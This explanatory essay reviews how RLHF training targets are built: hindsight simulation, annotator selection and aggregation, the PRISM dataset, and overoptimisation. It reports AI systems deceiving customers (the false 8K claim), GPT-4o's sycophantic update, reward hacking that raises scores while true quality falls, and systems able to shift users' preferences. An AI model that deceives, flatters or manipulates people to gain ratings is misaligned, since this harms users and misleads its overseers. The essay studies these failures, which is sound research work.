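In interviews, some participants described learning things they couldn't have known at first. One had relied on ChatGPT and told her colleagues about a workplace policy with complete confidence, but one of them then pointed out that it had been repealed. Another realized a recipe was confusing only when she tried to cook it, though she hadn't rated that conversation through the extension. Some participants revised their ratings upward. One discussed a school project, then read several papers and raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy.

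The study had no comparison group that rated answers again after the same delay without acting on them. In the three-day retest of chatbot answers described earlier, people changed about a third of their judgments although the researchers gave them no new information. Random changes should go in both directions, but if the first ratings were near the top of the scale, most ratings could only go down. Asking people whether they would rate an answer differently also invites them to change their rating, and one participant said the repeated surveys had made her more critical of the chatbot's praise. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also acknowledge that a matching email doesn't show that the person acted on the advice. Their results make it plausible that people think less of some answers after using them, but don't establish how often the consequences are the reason.

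### Simulating what happens next

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice to collect labels would be hard to justify. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed hindsight simulation, a method that shows evaluators simulated consequences before they judge.

The main test takes place in an imaginary online shop. In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture) and wants the cheapest one available. Televisions A and C both have 8K, and cost $1,860 and $1,438 respectively. B costs $1,010, but the shop's data doesn't give its resolution. The chatbot can see this information, while the customer has to ask for it. After the conversation, the customer buys one of the televisions or leaves.

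In the version that represents ordinary RLHF, an evaluator compares two such conversations at this point and picks the one with the more satisfying service. With hindsight simulation, another model first predicts the result of the purchase, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K, and the evaluator sees that result before choosing. The rest of the training is the same.

Liang and colleagues used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, as both customer and evaluator during training, so neither version learned from people's labels. They checked this substitute against 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and its preferred shop matched the majority's choice every time.

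They scored each purchase by its "true utility". Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Television C would score 1, and A would score 1,438/1,860 = 0.77.

The chatbot trained on immediate judgments told the customer that B had 8K and was the cheapest choice, and the simulated customer bought it. Across the test scenarios, satisfaction with one small model trained this way averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility was −0.71. With hindsight simulation, satisfaction was only 0.41, but true utility was 0.18.

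Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people, who each shopped with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement and chose whether to keep or return it. Finally, everyone rated the service again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
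| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, but their second ratings differed by more than a point. A developer who collected only the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot.

Participants only pretended to buy a television. They learned the result within minutes and never had to live with their choice. The shop is also an easy case because the facts about each television were settled before the conversation began, so an annotator with the product specifications could have caught the false claim about B immediately. The experiment is good evidence for giving evaluators more information, but it is weaker evidence about advice like Tom's, which depends on how another person will react.

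### How much depends on the simulation

A customer's expectations depend on what the chatbot has told him, so a chatbot trained on immediate ratings can get higher ratings by falsely raising those expectations. Liang and colleagues avoid this by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's input. The simulator may still be wrong about the television, but the chatbot's claims can't influence its errors.

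This makes the method fairly tolerant of random mistakes. If the simulator gives the wrong result 20% of the time, a purchase based on a false claim will look successful in 20% of cases and one based on accurate advice in 80%, so the labels will still favour accurate advice. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the same small model they were training, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12 but stayed far above the −0.71 from immediate judgments.

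A systematic mistake is more serious. If the simulator wrongly predicts that every television from a certain brand has 8K, evaluators will reward the chatbot for recommending that brand to people who need 8K. Such mistakes are much more likely when simulating how Tom's manager would respond to his email than when checking a product feature.

The simulation also has to cover a long enough period. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the evaluator's comparison can miss when she sees the first N steps of what follows. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the reward at each step can vary by at most R, the missing part is at most

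γ^(N+1) × R/(1 − γ).

With daily steps, γ at 0.9 and R at 1, this is 1.09 after 20 days and 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes that she sees what really happens, so a longer simulation helps only if it stays accurate.

Even an accurate simulation can leave out what would have happened otherwise. In another of the researchers' examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with hindsight simulation told him that only the $950 model had them, and he bought it, although a $770 model had them too. The evaluator would see that he got the racks he needed, but not that he paid $180 too much. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that reveals everything about all the options. A real follow-up can't do that, for the same reason that Tom never learns how answer B would have turned out.

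### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, is the best-known case of a company relying too heavily on immediate reactions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

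In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and described the training. OpenAI combines several reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

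A modest change in weights can make a flattering answer outscore an honest one. Suppose the flattering answer scores one point lower on the primary signal and two points higher on user ratings. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's accounts give no weights.

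OpenAI found no serious problem in its standard evaluations before the release, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to win quick approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

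After restoring the earlier version, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and long-term user satisfaction. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reported that OpenAI had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, but gave no figures or method. It also said that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. A return visit comes later than a thumbs-up, but people may go back to a chatbot because it flatters them.

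We can't tell from this case how much damage the thumbs ratings did. The same update included changes to memory and newer data, and OpenAI's early view was that each change may have contributed once they were combined. It published no test of the thumbs signal on its own. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky, whereas OpenAI still considered the signal often useful. Neither account mentions asking users to rate answers again after acting on them, so we don't know whether later ratings would have prevented the problem. Immediate feedback may even have helped expose it, since OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other signals, in the two days after the release.

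### Whether later judgments are better

Later judgments have their own sources of error, and luck is the most obvious. Suppose sound advice leads to a good result 70% of the time and poor advice 40% of the time. If one person follows each, the person with the sound advice does better in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of cases and worse in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. So when their results differ, the poor advice looks better more than a fifth of the time. Over many independent cases, though, the labels will favour the sound advice overall. Hindsight simulation can average out luck in the same way by sampling many possible outcomes, if the simulator gets their probabilities right.

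Faulty memory doesn't average out so easily. After his manager refuses, Tom may decide that the refusal was obvious all along and blame the chatbot for a risk he had understood and accepted. People who know how something turned out commonly overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Gebreegziabher and colleagues accept that they can't separate this bias from better judgment or changed expectations. Their extension helped people remember by showing them the original exchange, and participants who agreed to share their browsing history found that history useful for retracing their reasoning. In Wu's experiment, though, people defended answers they had rejected moments before, so relying on anyone's unaided memory of why they took advice a month ago seems unwise.

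Ratings can also change because people get used to a chatbot. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model every day for five days. How useful, competent and close the model seemed to them depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it used personal information about them. A second rating could therefore differ from the first even if the advice had no consequences.

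A developer who collects users' later judgments also has to decide which answer each judgment applies to. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot about ambiguous romantic signals and is told each time that the other person is probably just busy. No single reply is clearly wrong, but after several weeks the replies may have kept the user from assessing the relationship honestly. The user's eventual regret doesn't show which reply should have been different. Anderson and colleagues add that such outcomes are sparse and noisy, so developers tend to train on immediate reactions, which are plentiful. They also concede that users' answers to follow-up questions can be biased and that collecting them can intrude on privacy.

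*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial in which 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% of participants answered questions again two to three weeks later, and 75.6% of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it. Their well-being had dipped temporarily, but the advice made no lasting difference compared with talking about hobbies, so an immediate measurement would have made the advice look worse than the later one did.

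If a whole conversation has no detectable lasting effect on well-being, a later well-being score is unlikely to show which of two answers in it was better. But people whose chatbot had access to their personal details reported higher well-being at the follow-up than people whose chatbot did not. Later measurements may therefore be more useful for comparing versions of a system across thousands of people than for labelling individual answers.

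## How many people's labels become one target

A developer usually trains one reward model on labels from many people. Someone has to decide who the annotators are, what to tell them, whose labels to keep and what to do when annotators disagree. Each decision changes whose views the training target reflects.

### Choosing and instructing the annotators

InstructGPT is still a useful example because developers have published so little about their annotators since 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found no details about the annotators for GPT-4.

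Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers from best to worst, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and named the cultural groups and topics for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement with the researchers and a grade of 6.

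A test like this can exclude careful people with different tastes. A candidate might always prefer the blunter answer, while the researchers prefer the warmer one. If tone decides 30 of 100 test pairs and he agrees with the researchers about the other 70, he scores 70% and falls below the passing mark.

The instructions also shaped the labels. The researchers told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If a user asked for something risky, the same contractor could prefer a full answer under the first instruction and a refusal under the second. The researchers revised the instructions during the project and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room.

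Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They also named the contractors and the customers who wrote most of the prompts as influences. OpenAI had picked those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American, and three quarters were under 35. The researchers didn't claim that they, the contractors or the customers were the right source of preferences.

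The researchers tested whether the results held for other people. A second group of contractors, hired through the same suppliers but without a screening test, preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. The researchers also split the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of people in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of people in the group left out 69.6% of the time. So the reward models had learned more than the quirks of a few individuals. But GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, so even people with very different tastes could agree that InstructGPT was better.

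### Checking whose labels to keep

Developers commonly check annotators by how often they agree with one another and with experts, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024). Such agreement was hard to get even in early work. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues gave Scale AI's workers written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had judged. Both groups chose the best of four texts, so guessing would produce 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with the workers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task.

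In OpenAI's next project, on summaries, the researchers trained the workers more closely and gave them regular feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that workers and researchers agreed 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Those comparisons had two options, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly. They do suggest that with enough coaching, workers can agree with researchers about as often as researchers agree with each other.

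High agreement is a drawback if the aim is to learn what people outside the company want. Ziegler and colleagues also warned against using the same workforce to train and evaluate a model. Good results would show that the model had fitted those people's judgments, but not that their judgments captured what the researchers cared about.

Automatic checks can remove unusual tastes too. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose training on the choices that ordinary users make when a chatbot shows them two answers. Users know what they wanted, but some click carelessly. To find the careful ones, Cai and Li take the two answers from a stronger and a weaker model and assume that a user picks the stronger model's answer with probability

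1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2),

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and μ is how often a fully attentive person would pick the stronger model. In the main version of the method, μ is the same for everyone, and engineers or language experts can estimate it by labelling a few dozen pairs.

If μ is 0.7, an attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, and a user choosing at random picks it 50%. A user who reads every answer carefully but often prefers the weaker model's plainer style might also pick the stronger model half the time. His η would be 0, and the developer would discard his labels as careless. Cai and Li recognise that μ may vary between users, and suggest grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account.

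### Three roles for an annotator

Whether a developer should discard an unusual label depends on the annotators' role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three possible roles.

Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They should then answer as the designers would, and the designers may always overrule them. Alternatively, annotators may provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether it finds a joke offensive. Finally, annotators may have the authority to decide on behalf of the people they represent. Their decision then gives the developer a reason to change the system, even if the developer thinks the decision is wrong.

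If 60 annotators out of 100 prefer one answer and 40 prefer the other, the split has a different meaning in each role.

| Role | What the 60–40 split means | What the pooled result represents |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | The 40 misread what the designers want, or the instructions were unclear | The designers' preferences |
| Evidence about a fact | The 40 are probably wrong | An estimate of the fact |
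| Evidence about a community | The community is divided roughly 60–40 | That community's preferences, if the annotators are typical of it |
| Authority | The 60 outvoted the 40, and nobody made an error | A decision |

The term "human preferences" is accurate only when annotators' labels are used as evidence of what a community prefers. Even then, if the annotators split 60–40, the finding is the split, not the majority's answer. If annotators are applying the designers' judgment to more cases, their labels record the designers' preferences. Labels that answer a factual question, such as the right dose of a drug, aren't about preferences. If the labels are votes, they produce a decision that many of the voters may not prefer.

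The role also determines whether a majority vote makes sense. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports that human annotators' scores matched those of subject experts about 70% of the time. If each annotator had a 70% chance of being right about a fact, and their errors were independent, the majority of five would be right about 84% of the time. A majority vote therefore improves labels about facts, but when the labels are meant to record a community's views, it removes the disagreement, which is part of what they should record.

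Coyne classes InstructGPT mainly as a case of extending the designers' judgment, because OpenAI's researchers screened for annotators who agreed with them. In its early work, Anthropic let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by agreement, which fits the role of giving evidence. Neither project fit one role exactly. OpenAI also asked candidates which groups' sensitivities they understood, which would matter more if they were giving independent evidence, and Anthropic's staff discussed hard cases with annotators in a chat channel.

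Mixing the roles can spoil the data. If annotators are told only that answers should be "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one may try to guess company policy, another may apply her own standards, and a third may imagine what the public would say. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. It can also mislead the public, since a company could remove everyone who disagreed with its staff and still present its model as reflecting the judgment of ordinary people. The annotators would then seem partly responsible for a harmful answer, although the company had kept control.

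### How one score combines conflicting labels

Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had a label from only one contractor, because more labels would have cost too much. There was therefore no vote on most pairs, and the contractors' differing preferences were combined only when the reward model was trained to fit everyone's labels with a single set of scores.

The annotator's identity is part of a label's hidden context because it affects the choice but the reward model never receives it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when a developer fits Bradley–Terry scores to such labels, the scores rank the answers by Borda count, an old voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others. This result assumes unlimited data, every pair compared equally often, and a reward model free to give each answer any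 score.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers to one prompt A over B over C, and the other 40% rank them B over C over A. The table gives the share of annotators who choose the answer on the left over each rival.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

A beats both rivals by a majority, but B has the highest average because everyone prefers it to C. B therefore gets the top score, and the language model learns to favour B. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also include each answer's even contest with itself in the average, which doesn't change the order.)

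This follows from how the fitting works. Minimising the loss moves each score until the answer's predicted wins add up to its observed wins. For answer a, with the sums running over its rivals b,

Σ 1/(1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b))) = Σ P(a over b).

An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so it must also have a higher observed average. In this example, the best fit puts B about 0.31 above A and C about 1.24 below A. The reward model therefore predicts that people will choose B over A about 58% of the time, but 60% of them choose A.

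B is a reasonable winner in some ways. Everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 40% rank A last, and a committee looking for a compromise might well choose B. But few developers are likely to have chosen this rule deliberately, and it makes the result depend on which answers happen to be compared. Without C, A would have scored ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 above B.

The rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If 60 of every 100 people favour A and 21 of those 60 pretend to rank C above B, B's average falls to (0.4 + 0.79)/2 = 0.595, and A wins with 0.6. Paid annotators would seldom know enough about their colleagues' choices, or care enough about the result, to try this. An organised group of users who know that their clicks train a chatbot might know and care enough.

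### When a minority has more at stake

Borda count uses only the order in which people rank answers, so a mild preference counts as much as a strong one. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American school pupils apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from low-income families. Training on their feedback would make the chatbot mention the grant less, which would help the majority slightly and seriously harm the pupils who depend on the money.

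Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users lose 1 point of value when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning it then adds an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points per user. But 80% of users choose the answer that leaves it out, so that answer scores ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 higher.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value. The fitted scores do recover it when people's individual departures from the average behave like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. That may fairly describe small differences in taste, but it fails when an answer matters far more to one group than to everyone else. The researchers also caution that a system that gives more weight to the strongest preferences could end up serving whoever holds the most extreme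 ones.

Sometimes the hidden context is the question an annotator was answering. In the Anthropic comparisons that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, some annotators picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on each set and a third on both. They tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response.

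| Labels used for training | Scored the harmful response higher | Predicted which answer people found more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

For a quarter of the jailbreaks, the model trained on both sets ranked the harmful response higher. A person who knew which question each label answered could have decided that safety comes first for dangerous requests. The combined labels don't contain that information, so the fitting procedure determined the trade-off.

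### How far people differ

These examples assume that people disagree in ways that matter, and the PRISM dataset provides some of the best public evidence of how much they do. Kirk and colleagues linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it, context that most datasets leave out. They recruited people born in 75 countries, including samples from Britain and the United States that roughly matched each country's census by age, sex and ethnicity. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. Kirk and colleagues asked them to hold two conversations about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial where they lived.

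People largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided about whether it should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and answers spread widely on both sides. Differences also remained when people raised the same subject. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants wrote near-identical prompts asking whether God exists.

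The ranking of the 21 models depended on which participants the researchers counted. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings of the best models.

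In another simulation, a small group picked one model for everybody. When only men chose, the model tended to suit other people less well than one picked by a representative sample. When 100 white participants chose, the average outcome for the whole population was, if anything, better than when a representative 100 chose. But non-white participants were worse off, which a developer who checked only the average would have missed.

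Even the model that Americans chose most often was their favourite only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside up to three others. That is well above the 25% expected from guessing among four, and many who preferred another model may still have found it acceptable. PRISM's participants were all English-speaking online workers, and disproportionately white, Western and educated, so it may understate how much people differ worldwide.

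*Whose Gold?* (2026) compares different populations of annotators and reports that they disagree a great deal about individual items, although this disagreement does not show up in a ranking of only a few systems. Reward models are trained on the individual items, so two groups of annotators could agree about which chatbot is best and still produce different reward models.

### Why annotators disagree

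The rate at which people disagree doesn't show whether they have different preferences or are choosing inconsistently. In the three-day retest described earlier, people repeated their own choices 68% of the time. Two people with identical preferences and that much random error would also agree with each other 68% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time, and without repeated items nobody can tell how much of the 27% disagreement came from real differences between them.

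Agreement also varies with the question. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of people agreed only 56% of the time about which of two arguments was more persuasive. We would expect that rate if every comparison split people about two to one.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined the causes more directly, sorting 100 examples of disagreement from each of two preference datasets. Annotators disagreed about how long an answer should be, how to lay it out, whether the model should have refused, and which of two refusals was better. For many requests, particularly creative ones, the choice came down to personal taste. Earlier work had found that annotators as a group favour longer answers, but individuals often differed on this. A reward model that learns the group's average will push a chatbot to give longer answers even to people who prefer short ones.

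People with the same values can still label a text differently because the text or the labeling rules are ambiguous. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examines how people and language models classify texts by a set of written rules. The models disagreed with people, and with each other, mostly on the texts that people also disagreed about. The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement comes from this kind of ambiguity.

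Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the choice of annotator either. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that any two of the models it tested gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of the same examples, even when both models came from the same family. It estimates that human annotators would probably conflict more often.

### Legitimacy without matching anyone

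A defender of pooled labels can reply that the target doesn't need to match anybody's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues argue that no system can be aligned to everyone's preferences at once. Even *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which presents a dataset meant to bring more people's preferences into training, doesn't recommend that a system follow every preference it finds. Parliaments also pass laws that no voter would have written, and people who lose a fair vote can have good reason to accept the result.

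The comparison with a parliament is reasonable, but it sets a high standard. Nobody elects annotators, so Coyne argues that their authority has to come from being a random or representative sample of the people they decide for. The developer must also agree to accept their decisions and not interfere, which rules out removing annotators who disagree with its staff. The wording of the question matters too. Annotators asked whether a system should be able to produce a certain output can tell that they are making a decision, but those asked whether the output is offensive may not know whether to give their own opinion or guess other people's.

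The pool also needs a fair way to settle disagreements. Majority rule is the usual choice, and Coyne notes that it is easier to defend when the same people vote on many issues, because those who lose one vote may win another. It is harder to defend when the same minority loses every time, as the low-income pupils would if the chatbot followed the majority on every question about money. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to annotators from a minority group when an answer particularly affects that group. Borda count might also be fair, but a developer who uses it by default hasn't chosen it or explained it to anyone.

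InstructGPT met few of these conditions, and OpenAI didn't claim it had. PRISM's British and American samples are closer to representative, but no developer had agreed to follow the participants' decisions.

Many questions don't need a legislature to settle them. Coyne thinks a company may decide for itself whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral, since it owns the product and its reputation is at stake. It should consult knowledgeable people about a drug dose, and a representative sample of the community about what is offensive. He reserves a legislature's authority mainly for political controversies, where reasonable people keep disagreeing and the answers affect everyone. A company can openly defend using its own judgment about tone, as long as it doesn't present the result as humanity's preferences.

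Labelers' authority to speak for a chatbot's users also needs renewing. People who started using the chatbot in 2026 never authorized the pool of labelers that fairly represented its users in 2024.

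## What optimisation does with an incomplete and fixed target

A reward model that leaves something out is riskier as a training target than as a description of annotators' choices, where the omission only makes it less informative. In training, a system may sacrifice a quality that earns no reward to strengthen one that does. A fixed target also causes problems when the system can change what people want.

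### Qualities that the target omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in a system's target. They assume that more of every attribute is better, resources are limited, and the system keeps raising its score on that target as far as it can.

Their example is a site that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. No value can fall below zero. The designer's target is revenue plus engagement, and the site starts out strong on diversity and well-being.

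| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Target | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The optimisation benefits the designer up to the midway point, because revenue and engagement were so low that raising them took little from the attributes outside the target. After that it does harm. The last step adds 0.07 to each attribute in the target and removes a whole point from each one outside it.

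Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If any of it were left, the system could trade it for a little more of something in the target. This need not be a disaster, and in the table the minimum of zero limits the damage. Their main theorem concerns omitted attributes that can fall much further. It assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable, for instance because each extra unit of an attribute is worth less or takes more resources than the one before. Under that assumption, optimisation will eventually push total value for the designer below any given level if an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum for that level. This holds whichever attributes the designer included in the target and whichever algorithm the system uses.

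Preference data fits these assumptions only loosely. A reward model scores the whole answer, so its score can reflect qualities that nobody listed. The most likely omissions are things annotators can't see, such as a suppressed error message or how the user feels a month later. Some qualities also don't compete much in practice, because an answer can usually be both polite and correct. And the penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far optimisation goes. The theorem explains how a gap in the target can lead to a loss, but developers can't use it to predict how large the loss will be.

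### Stopping early and changing the target

The site's designer would have had the best possible result if she had stopped the system midway, when the value of her target was 10. But the value rose from 2 to 10, then to 14 and 14.14, and she could not have told from those figures that 10 was the place to stop.

An off switch doesn't guarantee a benefit either. In the worst case, the system begins by destroying a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, so the only safe choice is never to switch it on. To get a better guarantee, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the system wastes nothing, so whatever it takes from the omitted attributes goes into the target.

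The designer can then make progress by revising the target at regular intervals. Each time, she includes the attributes for which a small amount of resources adds the most value. At the start these are revenue and engagement, where it adds seven times as much as it would for diversity or well-being. This advantage shrinks as the system works and disappears when all four attributes reach 5, so she knows to stop then. The system also has to work slowly enough for her to react.

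Another remedy is to forbid the system from changing anything outside the target. This is safe but achieves nothing here, because holding diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units, and revenue and engagement already use the other 2.

Combining the two remedies works best. The designer puts the attribute with the highest return and the one with the lowest into the target and holds the rest fixed. With revenue and diversity in the target, the system moves them from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5, and the total rises to 18. She then does the same with engagement and well-being, which raises the total to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure reaches the best possible state if value and costs satisfy certain mathematical conditions.

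All of this requires the designer to know how much each attribute currently matters. One of those attributes is community well-being, which the paper describes as extremely hard to measure. A developer who collects new comparisons every month updates the target, but the update adds a missing quality only if the new annotators can see that quality and the question leads them to consider it.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

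Researchers have seen a pattern similar to the second half of that table in language models. In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed reward model in place of human annotators, trained other reward models on its choices, and optimised language models against those. This let them compare the score a developer would see with the "true" score from the fixed model. The true score first rose with the square root of the distance from the starting model, then levelled off and fell, which researchers call overoptimisation.

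Keeping the highest-scoring of n answers, as Wu did in the experiment with reversed labels, is called best-of-n selection. For this method, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the curve as

true reward = d₀ + d₁√K − d₂K,

where K grows with the logarithm of n and the other quantities are constants fitted to the data. With invented values of 0, 2 and 0.25 for the constants, the true reward is 3 at K = 4, peaks at 4 when K = 16, and is back to 0 at K = 64. DPO shows the same pattern, sometimes before training has gone once through the data.

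An inaccurate reward model doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the top one does no harm. The curve depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimisation selects.

More labels reduce such errors, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simplified case in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that, with M comparisons and a distance of at most K from the starting model, the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

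σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is one half, 1,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.7σ, and doubling that limit would take about a trillion. Optimising further than the data supports brings no more improvement and risks a decline.

Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons supplied by a much larger one with 70 billion parameters. The relationship they had predicted accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. But the large model's scoring never changed and its labels reflected that scoring fully, so the experiments measure the harm from having too few labels, not from labels that leave something out or have gone out of date.

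Overoptimisation also appears when developers replace comparisons with written criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to satisfy lists of criteria for medical and scientific answers, with one language model as the judge. A stronger model that played no part in training graded answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, the scores given by the training judge rose to 72%, while those given by the stronger model peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined. On the scientific questions, the stronger model's scores fell by more than 21 points from their peak within 600 steps. Consistently harsher grading cannot explain why the stronger model's scores rose and then fell, although Yang and colleagues accept that its errors might have changed as the answers did.

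Leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always worked, reduced the damage. Late in training, dropping half of them raised the largest model's score from the stronger judge by 2 points on the medical questions and 7 on the scientific ones. Scores still fell after their peak. Randomly dropping criteria makes the target harder to exploit but doesn't supply any that were missing from the original list.

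### When the system can change the person

So far, what the designer wants has stayed the same. Reinforcement learning normally assumes this too. It describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the situations a system can be in, the actions it can take, the chance that each action leads to each new situation, and one reward function that scores what happens.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends this to a Dynamic Reward MDP. It adds the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change which state she is in.

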